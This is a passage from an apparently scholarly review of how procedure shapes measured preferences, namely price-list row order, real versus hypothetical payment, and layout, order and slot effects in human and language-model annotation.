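Never switching, where a person picks the same option in every row, is harder to interpret. The person may have a strong preference, or may be pressing the same button to get through the survey. The researcher can sometimes tell which if the good has a fixed cash value, but most goods don't. In one study in Uganda, people could buy a card that was worth 1,400 shillings in cash, at prices from 0 to 2,000 shillings. Someone who bought the card at every price had plainly made a mistake, and so had someone who refused it at every price,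 even when it was free.

Other mistakes don't show up in the data, such as switching exactly once but in the wrong row. Researchers sometimes make this worse by asking only for a single switching point, or by ending the list at the first switch. The results look cleaner, but they still contain the mistakes, and researchers end up analysing them as real differences between people.

### Electricity or cash in Cape Town

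To study mistakes and row order together, Jack and colleagues asked 506 people in a Cape Town survey to choose between cash and vouchers for prepaid electricity. The better option in each row was worth 100 rand. In the first five rows, the voucher was worth R100 and the cash rose from R60 to R80, R92, R97 and R99. In the other five, the cash was worth R100 and the voucher fell from R99 to R60. One randomly drawn decision was paid out.

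The rows appeared in this order for 271 randomly chosen people and in reverse for the other 235. Each row had its own screen on a tablet, and the voucher appeared at random on the left or the right. Everyone had already done a practice list with sweets.

About 46% of people switched once, 24% switched more than once and 30% never switched. Only one person always pressed the same side of the screen, so the never-switchers weren't just tapping in one place. But the never-switchers' choices depended on the order of the list. 63% of them always took the voucher when the list opened with the voucher worth more, compared with 45% when it opened with the cash worth more.

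The model that Jack and colleagues fitted is a random-effects latent utility model. "Latent" means that it infers a value nobody observes directly, and "random effects" means that this value differs from person to person. Person i chooses the voucher in row t if

α + u_i + Δ_t + β_b·x_b + β_s·x_s > e_it

The terms are:

- α: the average amount, in rand, that people would give up to receive a voucher instead of cash
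- u_i: how far person i is from that average
- Δ_t: the value of the voucher minus the value of the cash in row t
- x_b: 1 if the list opened with the voucher worth more, −1 if it opened with the cash worth more
- x_s: 1 if the voucher was on the left, −1 if it was on the right
- β_b and β_s: the extra value, in rand, that the row order and the side of the screen give to the voucher
- e_it: a mistake, which can be different in every row

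Jack and colleagues assume that u_i and e_it are normally distributed around zero. If σ is the standard deviation of the mistakes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

P(voucher) = Φ((α + u_i + Δ_t + β_b·x_b + β_s·x_s) / σ)

With a logistic function instead of Φ, this would be close to a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for order and side, and in principle it could also be fitted to annotators' comparisons. Fixing the coefficient on Δ_t at 1 puts all the other numbers in rand.

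The model can separate preferences from mistakes because each person answers ten times. Her preference, u_i, is the same in every row, while her error, e_it, changes. Someone who takes the voucher nine times out of ten probably likes vouchers. Someone who goes back and forth is probably making mistakes, which raises σ. The method relies on answers from people who switch more than once, which other researchers discard. Without them, σ would shrink towards zero and the method might not work at all.

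The average person was willing to give up about 3.6 rand for the voucher (standard error 2.0). The row order had the same effect as adding 5.8 rand to the value of whichever option started out ahead (standard error 2.0). The standard deviation was 23 rand for mistakes and 42 rand for people's preferences.

Suppose a person with average preferences is choosing between a R99 voucher and R100 in cash, and the side of the screen has no effect. If the first row of the list favoured the voucher, the sum is 3.6 − 1 + 5.8 = 8.4 rand. Dividing by 23.4 gives 0.36, so she takes the voucher 64% of the time. If the first row favoured the cash, the sum for the same choice is 3.6 − 1 − 5.8 = −3.2 rand, and she takes the voucher 45% of the time.

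The side of the screen hardly mattered. Its estimated effect was 0.4 rand with a standard error of 0.65, so any effect was probably under 2 rand. Jack and colleagues had good reason to check. In Galaxy Zoo, a project where volunteers classify photographs of galaxies, volunteers judged the galaxy to be rotating anticlockwise in about 52% of early answers. They still chose anticlockwise more than 51% of the time when shown mirror images of the same galaxies, so they preferred either that answer or the position of its button.

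The usual ways of analysing a price list would have worked badly on the Cape Town data. The table shows the average value of a voucher over cash, in rand, by row order and method.

| Analysis | Voucher ahead at the start | Cash ahead at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Latent utility model | 8.9 | −2.4 |
| Range between first and last switch | 6.4 | −1.6 |
| First switch only | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Leaving out people who switched repeatedly | 8.7 | −3.9 |

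A researcher who used only one row order would conclude, depending on the order, either that people would pay nearly 9 rand to get a voucher or that they might slightly prefer cash. Even the latent utility model is misleading when fitted to data from only one order. Stopping at the first switch only appears to solve the problem, because it adds a second bias in the opposite direction. A person who makes an early mistake leaves the opening option too soon, which offsets the tendency to stay with it too long. This may be why some researchers who varied the order found no effect. Of the 23 willingness-to-pay studies that Jack and colleagues list, only three randomised the order of the rows and none randomised which side each option appeared on.

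Jack and colleagues suggest two reasons why people stay with the opening option. Their attention may fade as they answer similar questions, or their early choices may temporarily change what they want. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Its finding is also hard to reconcile with the French results, where lists that opened with a row in which the risky option was obviously better made people slightly more cautious. Anchoring on the first row evidently doesn't work the same way on every list.

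The estimate of 3.6 rand also assumes that one list pushes people towards the voucher as strongly as the other pushes them towards cash, so that the true value lies halfway between the two results. When Jack and colleagues added two more lists and relaxed this assumption, the push towards cash looked stronger. The correction works only for averages, so it cannot show how much of one person's preference came from the order of the rows.

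### Starting somewhere else

Row order had an even larger effect in Malawi. In *Elicitation Bias in Multiple Price Lists*, Holden, Tione and colleagues (2025) gave 906 farmers 20 lists each, about risk and about waiting for money. They went through the rows from the top, from the bottom, or by a rapid method that started at a random row.

Going row by row from either end shifted the switching point by up to 0.4 standard deviations. If answers are roughly normally distributed, that would move an average person to about the 66th percentile. In Cape Town, the gap between the two row orders was about 0.28 standard deviations of people's preferences. With the rapid method in Malawi, the starting point shifted answers by at most 0.08 standard deviations. The order of the lists also mattered, but less than the starting row.

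The rapid method was also quicker and less demanding, so it seems better suited to people who find numbers difficult. However, a small starting-point bias doesn't mean that the answers are right. Jack and colleagues warn that when a method closes in on the switching point step by step, one early mistake can throw off the result. A complete list can reveal some mistakes because it allows people to give inconsistent answers.

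All these experiments changed one list at a time. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) looked for effects of procedure in 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. The papers all used prospect theory, a model in which people can give too much or too little weight to a probability. One of its parameters, utility curvature, plays much the same role as r.

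The method of asking predicted the estimates better than any other feature of the studies. Curvature was lower when people filled in lists than when they made separate choices between two options, which fits the finding that lists make people more willing to take risks. The recorded features together explained about half of the variation in curvature between studies, and the method accounted for 37% of that half, or roughly 18% of the total. The method explained only about 8% of the total variation in the parameter that measures how strongly people respond to changes in probability.

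Imai and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because studies that used different methods may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Even so, an economist who borrows a value of r from another study should check how participants in that study were asked the question. Half of the variation in curvature has no known explanation, so using the same procedure won't guarantee the same answers.

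## When does real or larger payment change what people choose?

Experimental economists pay for choices because they expect unpaid answers to be careless or chosen to make the respondent look good. Some have recently begun to doubt that payment is worth the cost. In its call for papers for a special issue on the question, the journal Experimental Economics mentioned recent evidence that "incentivization may not always matter".

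Real payment could change the average answer, the noise in the answers, or the difference that a product feature makes, which economists call a treatment effect. Suppose researchers ask shoppers how much they would pay for a food product, and half of the shoppers see a sustainability label on it. If nobody has to hand over the money, the average price might be higher. The answers might also be noisier, because carelessness adds variation unrelated to what people want. Or the label might make a bigger difference than it would in a real shop. Payment can change one of these without changing another, which explains much of the disagreement about whether it matters.

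### The average answer

Older evidence suggests that payment often shifts the average answer. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 36 studies comparing hypothetical with real stakes. In 26 of them, the stakes affected the typical answer on at least one outcome. This is a lenient test, because a study with ten outcomes could easily find one shift by chance. The effect is clearest when people say what they would pay for public goods such as environmental protection. They overstate this amount by 35% to 200%, depending on the estimate.

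Choices about risk seem to depend less on payment. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) ran one of the largest recent tests. Their main comparison used 1,480 of the 1,727 people who completed it (821 clients of a German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students). Everyone received a fixed fee, and a randomly chosen group also received the proceeds of one randomly drawn task. The four tasks were standard measures of risk-taking: Holt and Laury's list, choices between a gamble and various guaranteed sums, a choice among six coin tosses, and a decision about how much of a sum to invest.

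Payment made no significant difference in ten of the twelve comparisons (four tasks in each of three groups). Both exceptions came from the Holt–Laury list, where paid students and paid professionals switched to the risky option about 0.4 and 0.5 rows later, respectively, than their unpaid counterparts. Two exceptions in twelve could be chance, though that is a little less likely given that both were on the same task. When 213 of the students came back six months later and swapped conditions, payment made no significant difference on any of the four tasks.

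In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money with an anonymous stranger. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 people recruited online to divide £1. One group played for real money, another had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and the third made a hypothetical choice. All three groups gave away about 42% on average, even though the unpaid group could look generous at no cost.

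The researchers then repeated the game with £5 and 308 new participants. The unpaid group still gave 41% (£2.05), but the paid group gave only 31% (£1.57). So payment did make people more selfish when the stake was larger. The comparison between £1 and £5 is less secure than the comparison between paid and unpaid people, because the two experiments took place four years apart and participants in the £1 experiment had done other tasks first.

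Another possible reason for the lack of a difference at £1 is that people do not believe a hypothetical choice is hypothetical. Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 299 more people how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Among those whose instructions called the payment hypothetical, the average guess was a 30% chance, and fewer than 30% ruled payment out. Instructions that asked people to imagine the situation were even less effective at convincing people that no one would be paid. Only a blunt statement that the money was not real worked reasonably well, with about 70% expecting no payment. In the published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), the researchers suggest that this confusion could explain why paid and unpaid groups so often make similar choices.

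The suggestion is plausible, and if it is right, many experiments have compared real payment with a vague hope of payment. But people were asked about payment just before they decided, which may have given them the idea that they might be paid. This group gave £1.64 when the instructions said "hypothetical", less than the £2.05 in the earlier experiment with the same wording. People who were certain they would be paid seemed to give less, but there were too few of them to be sure.

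These tasks have no correct answers. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether a large enough bonus helps people answer questions that do, using 1,236 students in Nairobi. The standard bonus for a correct answer was 130 shillings, about $1.30. The high bonus was 13,000 shillings, slightly more than the median student's monthly income. Everyone first answered one type of problem with no bonus, then another type with either the standard or the high bonus, assigned at random.

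One type of question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. A second type gives the accuracy of a breast cancer test and asks how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. The answer is about 8% because the disease is rare, but most people guess far too high. A third type asks which cards someone must turn over to check a rule.

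The high bonus made people spend 39% longer on each question. On bat-and-ball questions, correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. The other problems each came in an abstract and a more intuitive version. Changes on these ranged from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 7.5, and none was statistically significant. The experiment could not rule out improvements of up to 18 points on some of the questions, but it did rule out improvements of more than 3 or 4 points on the abstract ones.

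These effects were smaller than expected. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students for forecasts, and on average they expected the standard bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the high bonus to improve it by another 25%. The data on time suggest a smaller effect, since within each payment group, people who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Most participants seem to have lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which a bonus worth a month's income doesn't provide.

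### The noise around the average

Even if payment doesn't change the average answer, it might still be worth having because it makes people more careful. Smith and Walker (1993) surveyed 31 studies and found that in nearly all of them, paid answers were closer to what theory predicted. Camerer and Hogarth found nine experiments in which hypothetical stakes changed the spread of answers or how quickly they settled, usually for the worse. However, Fitzgerald points out that these studies measured noise in different ways and rarely reported how precise the measurements were.

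Newer studies give less support to the idea. Hackethal and colleagues found that payment made no significant difference to the spread of answers in any of their tasks. It also made no difference to the share of people who switched more than once on the Holt–Laury list, about 15%, or in general to how long people took. The rate of multiple switching was 23% among private investors and about 7% among students and professionals, so who was answering mattered much more than whether they were paid.

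In the dictator games, unpaid answers were less spread out than paid ones at both £1 and £5. With £1 at stake, the share of people who gave roughly half was 6 to 10 percentage points higher in the unpaid group, and slightly fewer gave everything away. An even split is the obvious answer when giving costs nothing, and the standard deviation is small when many people give the same answer, so the smaller spread is not evidence that unpaid people were more careful.

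A similar problem affects one of the experiments that Fitzgerald re-analysed, in which people decided whether to buy yoghurt. The standard deviation of their decisions was 0.16 lower when the purchase was hypothetical, and Fitzgerald takes this as evidence against the view that real stakes reduce noise. But the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer depends only on the share of people who say yes:

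standard deviation = √(p · (1 − p))

Hypothetical stakes raised that share by about 18 percentage points. If it rose from 73% to 91%, for example, the standard deviation would fall from 0.44 to 0.29, about as much as it fell in the data. So the drop is probably not additional evidence about how carefully people chose.

The effect of payment on effort is easier to see when the task is plainly work. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, measured how hard people worked for real and hypothetical rewards. Mentioning a hypothetical reward produced a little more effort than mentioning none, but much less than real money did, even when the researchers greatly increased the hypothetical sum. Raising the fixed base pay also increased effort, but paying for results was far more cost-effective.

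This is consistent with the Nairobi results, where participants spent no more time with the standard bonus than with no bonus, but did spend more with the high bonus. Payment can increase effort, but it improves the answers only if trying harder helps, and someone choosing between two gambles may have little to work out.

### The effect of a feature on the answer

Most experiments that compare real with hypothetical stakes vary nothing else, so they can only measure the first two kinds of change. Fitzgerald argues that this makes them a poor guide for modern economists, who mostly want to measure treatment effects.

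The argument uses a standard equation. Let Y be a person's answer, let D be 1 if she sees the feature of interest and 0 if she doesn't, and let S be 1 if the stakes are hypothetical and 0 if they are real. Then

Y = α + β₁·D + β₂·S + β₃·(D × S) + error

With real stakes, the feature changes the average answer by β₁. With hypothetical stakes, it changes the average answer by β₁ + β₃. The bias in the treatment effect is therefore β₃, the interaction between the feature and the stakes. Fitzgerald calls it interactive hypothetical bias. The traditional comparison of averages, or classical hypothetical bias, estimates something else:

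average effect of hypothetical stakes = β₂ + (share of people with D = 1) · β₃

If β₂ is large and β₃ is zero, unpaid people give very different answers, but the treatment effect is fine. If half of the people see the feature and β₂ is −½·β₃, the averages match perfectly however badly hypothetical stakes distort the treatment effect. And an experiment in which nobody sees the feature can't estimate β₃ at all. The same reasoning applies to differences between groups of people. Finding that students answer alike with and without payment would not show that a gap between doctors and students is the same in both cases, because payment might affect the doctors differently. (It will also matter for reward models, which learn from differences between answers.)

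To test whether this happens in practice, Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and something else. In the first, by Ceccato and colleagues (2018), dictators divided €5 between two envelopes. The money started either in their own envelope, so they had to give, or in the other person's, so they had to take. In the second, by Fang and colleagues (2021), people could buy one of two strawberry yoghurts or neither, and some shopped in a virtual-reality supermarket. The third was the Nairobi experiment, which also had an anchoring task. Students compared a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to reach Jupiter, with an irrelevant number of about 20 or 80, and then estimated it.

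The table shows what hypothetical stakes did to the average answer and to the effect of the feature, with standard errors in brackets.

| Experiment | Answer | Feature | Change in average answer | Change in the feature's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceccato and colleagues | Share given away, in % | Giving instead of taking | +9.3 (2.6) | −9.5 (5.2) |
| Fang and colleagues | Share of choices to buy, in % | Virtual-reality shop | +18 (4) | +5 (8) |
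| Enke and colleagues | Estimate from 0 to 100 | Anchor, per point | +6.0 (2.3) | +0.02 (0.07) |

The two columns of results measure different things, and in the first experiment they have opposite signs. If half of the dictators were in each version, hypothetical stakes made them about 14 percentage points more generous when they had to take and about 4.5 points more when they had to give.

None of the three interactions is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and only the first comes close. The other two are too imprecise to show that a researcher could have skipped payment and still measured the treatment effect about right, although their point estimates suggest this, despite a large bias in the averages. In the yoghurt experiment, hypothetical stakes could have changed the effect of virtual reality by anything from −11 to +21 percentage points. One of the hypothetical groups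 in that experiment also chose from photographs, which no paid group did.

Interactions are hard to measure, which is one reason so little evidence exists. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect, as in the first two rows of the table. A study therefore needs four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect.

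The third row probably deserves the least weight. Fitzgerald describes students who answered one anchoring question unpaid and another for money, but according to Enke and colleagues, each student did the anchoring task in only one part of the experiment, so both questions were unpaid or both were paid. The unpaid part also always came first, which mixes the effect of payment with any effect of order. The conclusion about anchoring still seems safe enough, because in Enke and colleagues' analysis, raising the irrelevant number by one point raised the answer by about half a point at every level of payment, including the high bonus, which was assigned at random.

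A better example of money changing a treatment effect comes from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. He asked people to make two choices, where X is a large prize:

- First choice: (A) X for certain, or (B) a 10% chance of 5X, an 89% chance of X and a 1% chance of nothing
- Second choice: (A) an 11% chance of X, or (B) a 10% chance of 5X

Many people choose A the first time and B the second time. Standard theory, in which a person weighs the utility of each prize by its probability, doesn't allow this. If nothing has a utility of zero, A is better in the first choice when

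u(X) > 0.10·u(5X) + 0.89·u(X)

Subtracting 0.89·u(X) from both sides leaves 0.11·u(X) > 0.10·u(5X), which is the condition for preferring A in the second choice. So the same share of people should choose A in both choices, and any gap measures the effect of a feature that ought to be irrelevant.

Allais thought that the pattern depended on very large prizes. Other economists have often assumed that people become more rational when enough money is at stake. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 955 students in Kenya. X was either 100 shillings (about $0.80) or 10,000 shillings, so the top prize was $4 or $400. The higher sum was worth four or five months' income to the typical student. People in the paid groups made only one of the two choices, because paying for one of two at random would have made option A's payoff uncertain. People in the hypothetical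 groups made both.

| Prizes | Chose A, first choice | Chose A, second choice | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Low, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| High, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

Multiplying the real prizes by 100 more than doubled the gap (p = 0.024). As Allais had argued, the larger sums made people's choices less consistent with expected utility theory.

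Gneezy and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to study high stakes but can't afford them use high hypothetical prizes rather than low real ones. This advice is well supported for estimating the share of people who choose A, because the high hypothetical groups came much closer to the high real groups than the low real groups did. The evidence is weaker for estimating the gap. Estimates from high hypothetical prizes were off by 6.7 points and those from low real prizes by 14.4, but the difference between these errors could easily be due to chance.

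These data also illustrate Fitzgerald's point better than the three re-analyses do. Take the first choice only, and let the feature D be the larger prizes. At low stakes, hypothetical questions made people more cautious, by 12.7 percentage points. At high stakes, they made people less cautious, by 8.2. In the equation, β₂ is 12.7 and β₃ is −20.9, so with half of the people at each stake size,

average effect of hypothetical stakes = 12.7 − 0.5 × 20.9 = 2.3

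The average effect of payment has a standard error of about 3.6, so a researcher who looked only at averages would report that payment makes no difference. But people became 41 points more cautious as real prizes grew, and only 20 points more cautious as hypothetical prizes grew. The difference between these two increases is nearly three times its standard error.

This is also how the null results on averages can be consistent with the scale effect that Holt and Laury found. In their 2005 data, real and hypothetical choices were almost the same at 1× and differed only at 20×. The recent null results mostly come from the low end of the scale. In the study by Hackethal and colleagues, prizes were about three times Holt and Laury's originals for students and about twelve times for investors, but the private investors had an average household income of nearly €4,300 a month, and the list had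 only a one-in-four chance of being paid out. An experiment like this can show that real payment hardly matters for small prizes, but not that people would respond the same way to real and hypothetical large prizes.

### Should researchers always pay?

In *Experimental methods* (2026), Gneezy thinks that economists have become too dogmatic about payment. Some of the objections concern motivation. A small payment can crowd out people's own reasons for doing a task well, so that someone who would have helped for nothing puts in only as much effort as the payment seems to merit. A very large payment can make people perform worse under pressure. Neither problem is obvious in the Nairobi data, where accuracy was slightly higher with the standard bonus than with none, and the high bonus didn't significantly reduce it on any task. But people answering puzzles in a laboratory may not have much motivation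 of their own to crowd out.

The stronger objection is that payment schemes can be hard to understand. Economists often pay people for reporting how likely they think something is, using a formula that makes the truth the most profitable answer. Danz and colleagues (2022) tested a popular version by telling people the correct probability in advance, so they only had to repeat it. When the instructions explained the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of people were consistently truthful. People were most truthful when the instructions left out the numerical details of the incentives.

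Price lists may have a similar drawback. Gneezy describes a study by Charness and colleagues (2018) that found no significant difference between men and women on a full Holt–Laury list, but found women clearly more cautious when each person saw only one of the ten rows. Charness and colleagues believe that the simpler question measures preferences better. A single row can also involve real money, so this is an argument against complicated lists rather than against real payment.

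Gneezy still wants payment to remain the standard practice, but would accept unpaid questions for secondary measures, such as a participant's attitude to risk in a study of something else. Gneezy also suggests that payment is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, so hypothetical choices may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know the direction. The Allais experiment supports this, since the gap was positive in all four rows of the table. Holt and Laury's experiments don't, because someone who used hypothetical prizes would have wrongly concluded that larger stakes don't make people more cautious.

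Fitzgerald would object to the unpaid secondary measures too. Researchers usually collect them to compare groups or look for correlations, and hypothetical stakes can distort both without changing the average. By June 2025, two well-known studies that found no difference in averages between real and hypothetical stakes had 46 citations together, and 15 of the citing articles used them to justify purely hypothetical data. Fitzgerald prefers to keep real stakes as the norm as a precaution, because nobody knows in advance which treatment effects depend on payment. That seems reasonable for experiments that measure treatment effects, although the algebra supports it better than the three re-analyses do.

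The norm does exclude researchers who can't afford it. As a compromise, Fitzgerald suggests paying for a random selection of participants or choices and telling participants the true odds. But this may not always have the same effect as certain payment. In the £5 dictator game, people with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave £2.12 on average, about the same as the unpaid group and much more than people whose payment was certain. The experiment varied only the payment, so it can't show whether treatment effects measured with a one-in-ten chance of payment would also match those measured without payment.

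## Do people who label data for models show the same effects?

Annotators are doing a job rather than choosing for themselves, so the laboratory results might not apply to them. The best evidence that layout affects annotators comes from an experiment with tweets that randomly assigned each person a version of the task. The evidence on task order and slots is thinner. Considerable evidence also shows that annotators contradict themselves, but the reason is often unclear.

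### The same tweets in five layouts

For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues hired 917 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five layouts, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout. The definitions were the same in all five layouts.

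| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate speech first, offensive language on the next screen | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language first, hate speech on the next screen | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

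Annotators applied the hate speech label a quarter more often in the fourth layout than in the first, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. Each layout had only about 180 annotators, but a difference this large is still unlikely to be chance. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because annotators who have ticked one box feel they have done enough, while separate questions make them think about each label. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

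The order of the two questions mattered less. Swapping them on consecutive screens changed the share labelled as hate speech by 1.4 percentage points and the share labelled as offensive language by 0.3. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as highly significant, but it is only about twice its standard error even if every label is treated as independent. Labels from the same person are not independent, so the true standard error is probably larger. The new experiment doesn't support an effect as large as the one in an earlier experiment they describe, where people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

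Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and compared their predictions for tweets outside the training data. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On hate speech, alpha for pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Layout may not be the reason they disagreed, because each classifier was also trained on labels from different people. No two groups used the same layout, so there is no baseline for how much classifiers would disagree when the layout is the same.

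The results for offensive language are more convincing. The four classifiers trained on labels from separate questions agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the single-screen classifier at only 0.68 to 0.75. All five were trained on labels from about the same number of people, so ordinary disagreement between annotators shouldn't make one classifier differ from the rest. However, classifiers predicted labels from the layout they were trained on no better than labels from other layouts, so the effect is probably modest compared with the difficulty of the task.

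Developers might use language models as labellers to avoid these effects. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models in twelve layouts. Six of the layouts also required a confidence score, which no human layout did, so the fairest comparison with human labellers uses the other six. The table shows the standard deviation across layouts of the share of labelled tweets, in percentage points.

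| Label | Human annotators | Language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

People and models didn't see the same layouts, since some of the models' layouts put six tweets in one prompt. But the comparison may still be biased in the models' favour, because the human figures include ordinary differences between five groups of people, while rerunning a model in the same layout changed its share of labels by only about 0.4 points.

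Layout also affected people and models differently. Putting both questions on one screen lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but putting both in one prompt, with offensive language first, raised the models' share by 2.7 points. A developer who tests a layout on people therefore can't assume that a model will respond the same way. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Across all combinations of model and layout, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

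### Earlier items and later labels

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used the same human labels to look for a task-order effect. With each successive tweet in a batch of 50, the share labelled as hate speech fell by 0.057 percentage points and the share labelled as offensive language fell by 0.090 points. By the end of the batch, a tweet was about 2.8 points less likely to be called hateful than at the start, and 4.5 points less likely to be called offensive. The tweets were in random order, so both shares should have stayed about the same if order made no difference.

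Beck and colleagues suggest that people became tired or bored, but the differences between layouts don't fit this explanation very well. When people went through their tweets a second time to look for hate speech, the share they labelled as hate speech fell by nearly 6 percentage points over the batch. The fall was less than 1 point when the second pass was for offensive language, although people should have been just as tired. These estimates are imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance.

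A bigger problem is that everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order. There were 60 batches, so the last position always held the same 60 tweets and the first position held another 60. If the tweets near the end happened to be milder, the share of labels would fall even if order had no effect. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order limits what they can conclude, and that a failure of the randomisation could also explain the decline.

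The published standard errors are about what you would get from 44,550 independent labels. But those labels describe only 3,000 tweets, each with 15 labels and a single position. If ρ is the correlation between two people's labels for the same tweet, the standard error should be larger by a factor of roughly

√(1 + 14ρ)

The agreement between layouts suggests that ρ is about 0.3 for hate speech and 0.4 for offensive language, which would make the standard errors 2.3 and 2.6 times as large. The declines would then be about 1.7 and 2.2 standard errors, down from 3.8 and 5.6. On this rough calculation, the evidence for an order effect looks suggestive at best.

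Earlier items could also affect later labels in a way this analysis would miss. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, asked annotators to rate how subjective 1,000 Estonian texts were, from 0 to 100. One annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next texts as more objective than they would have otherwise. If this one person's impression is right, a run of objective texts should push ratings the other way, and the two effects could cancel out in an average over a whole batch.

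None of these tasks involved choosing between two answers from a model. Preference comparisons may be less sensitive to earlier items, because the annotator can judge the two answers against each other. But after several prompts where accuracy mattered, she might favour accuracy over kindness in the next comparison. A direct test would give each annotator the same pairs in a different random order, then check whether her choices depended on what she had just read.

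### The answer in the second slot

Some evidence on slot effects comes from comparisons that developers use to train reward models. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI compare two responses to each prompt. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. Response 2 won 41.6% of the comparisons, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest had no clear winner.

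With roughly 9,000 pairs, this gap is more than five times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. Among pairs with a winner, the second response won 53.3% of the time. This is a small advantage, equivalent to adding 0.13 to the second response's score in the Bradley–Terry model when the two responses are otherwise equal.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The response people read last might make a stronger impression, which would be a slot effect. Or stronger models might have written more of the second responses, in which case the annotators were right to prefer them.

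Annotators rated each response separately before comparing the two. The second response got the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, as you would expect if the second responses were better. However, annotators could see both responses while rating them, so the order of the responses could have influenced these ratings too.

Pairs where one response was only "slightly better" account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points in the gap. A slot effect should matter most when the responses are close in quality. If the gap arose because stronger models had written more of the second responses, you would expect those responses to win more of the clear victories too. This weakly suggests a slot effect, but only random assignment to the slots could settle the question.

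Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 comparisons from three human datasets and report that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether people have a slot effect, because they shuffled the responses after people had chosen. Shuffling produces a figure close to 50% however strong the original slot effect was.

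The shuffled data do show slot effects in language models, which judged the responses in their new positions. GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. Even if the whole gap in the HelpSteer2 data is a slot effect, people were about as biased as the first two models and much less biased than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

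Individual judgments can also be very unstable even when the overall share choosing the first option is close to 50%. In *FiRE* (2026), Gao, Yang and colleagues had language models compare two translations, then swapped their order and asked again. On average, about a third of the verdicts on faithfulness, fluency and style changed. Some would probably have changed even if the order had stayed the same. A model that switches towards the first slot as often as towards the second would show no overall bias, and the same could be true of a person.

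### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem goes deeper than layout or slots, because annotators may have no preference for the task to measure. They divide responses into four kinds:

- **Non-attitude:** the person has no opinion but answers anyway. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months later.
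- **Constructed preference:** the person works out an opinion on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The psychologist Paul Slovic developed this idea. It could explain why people sometimes choose one option over another but give the other a higher rating.
- **Measurement artefact:** the person misunderstands the task or doesn't read the text.
- **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects a real view, though perhaps not a settled one.

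Ghafouri and colleagues checked how common inconsistent ratings were in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated a model's answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They looked for similar prompts rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

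Neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, the person may have thought one answer was better. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, using the same cut-offs, but that rate has the same weakness if many of those pairs also contain different answers.

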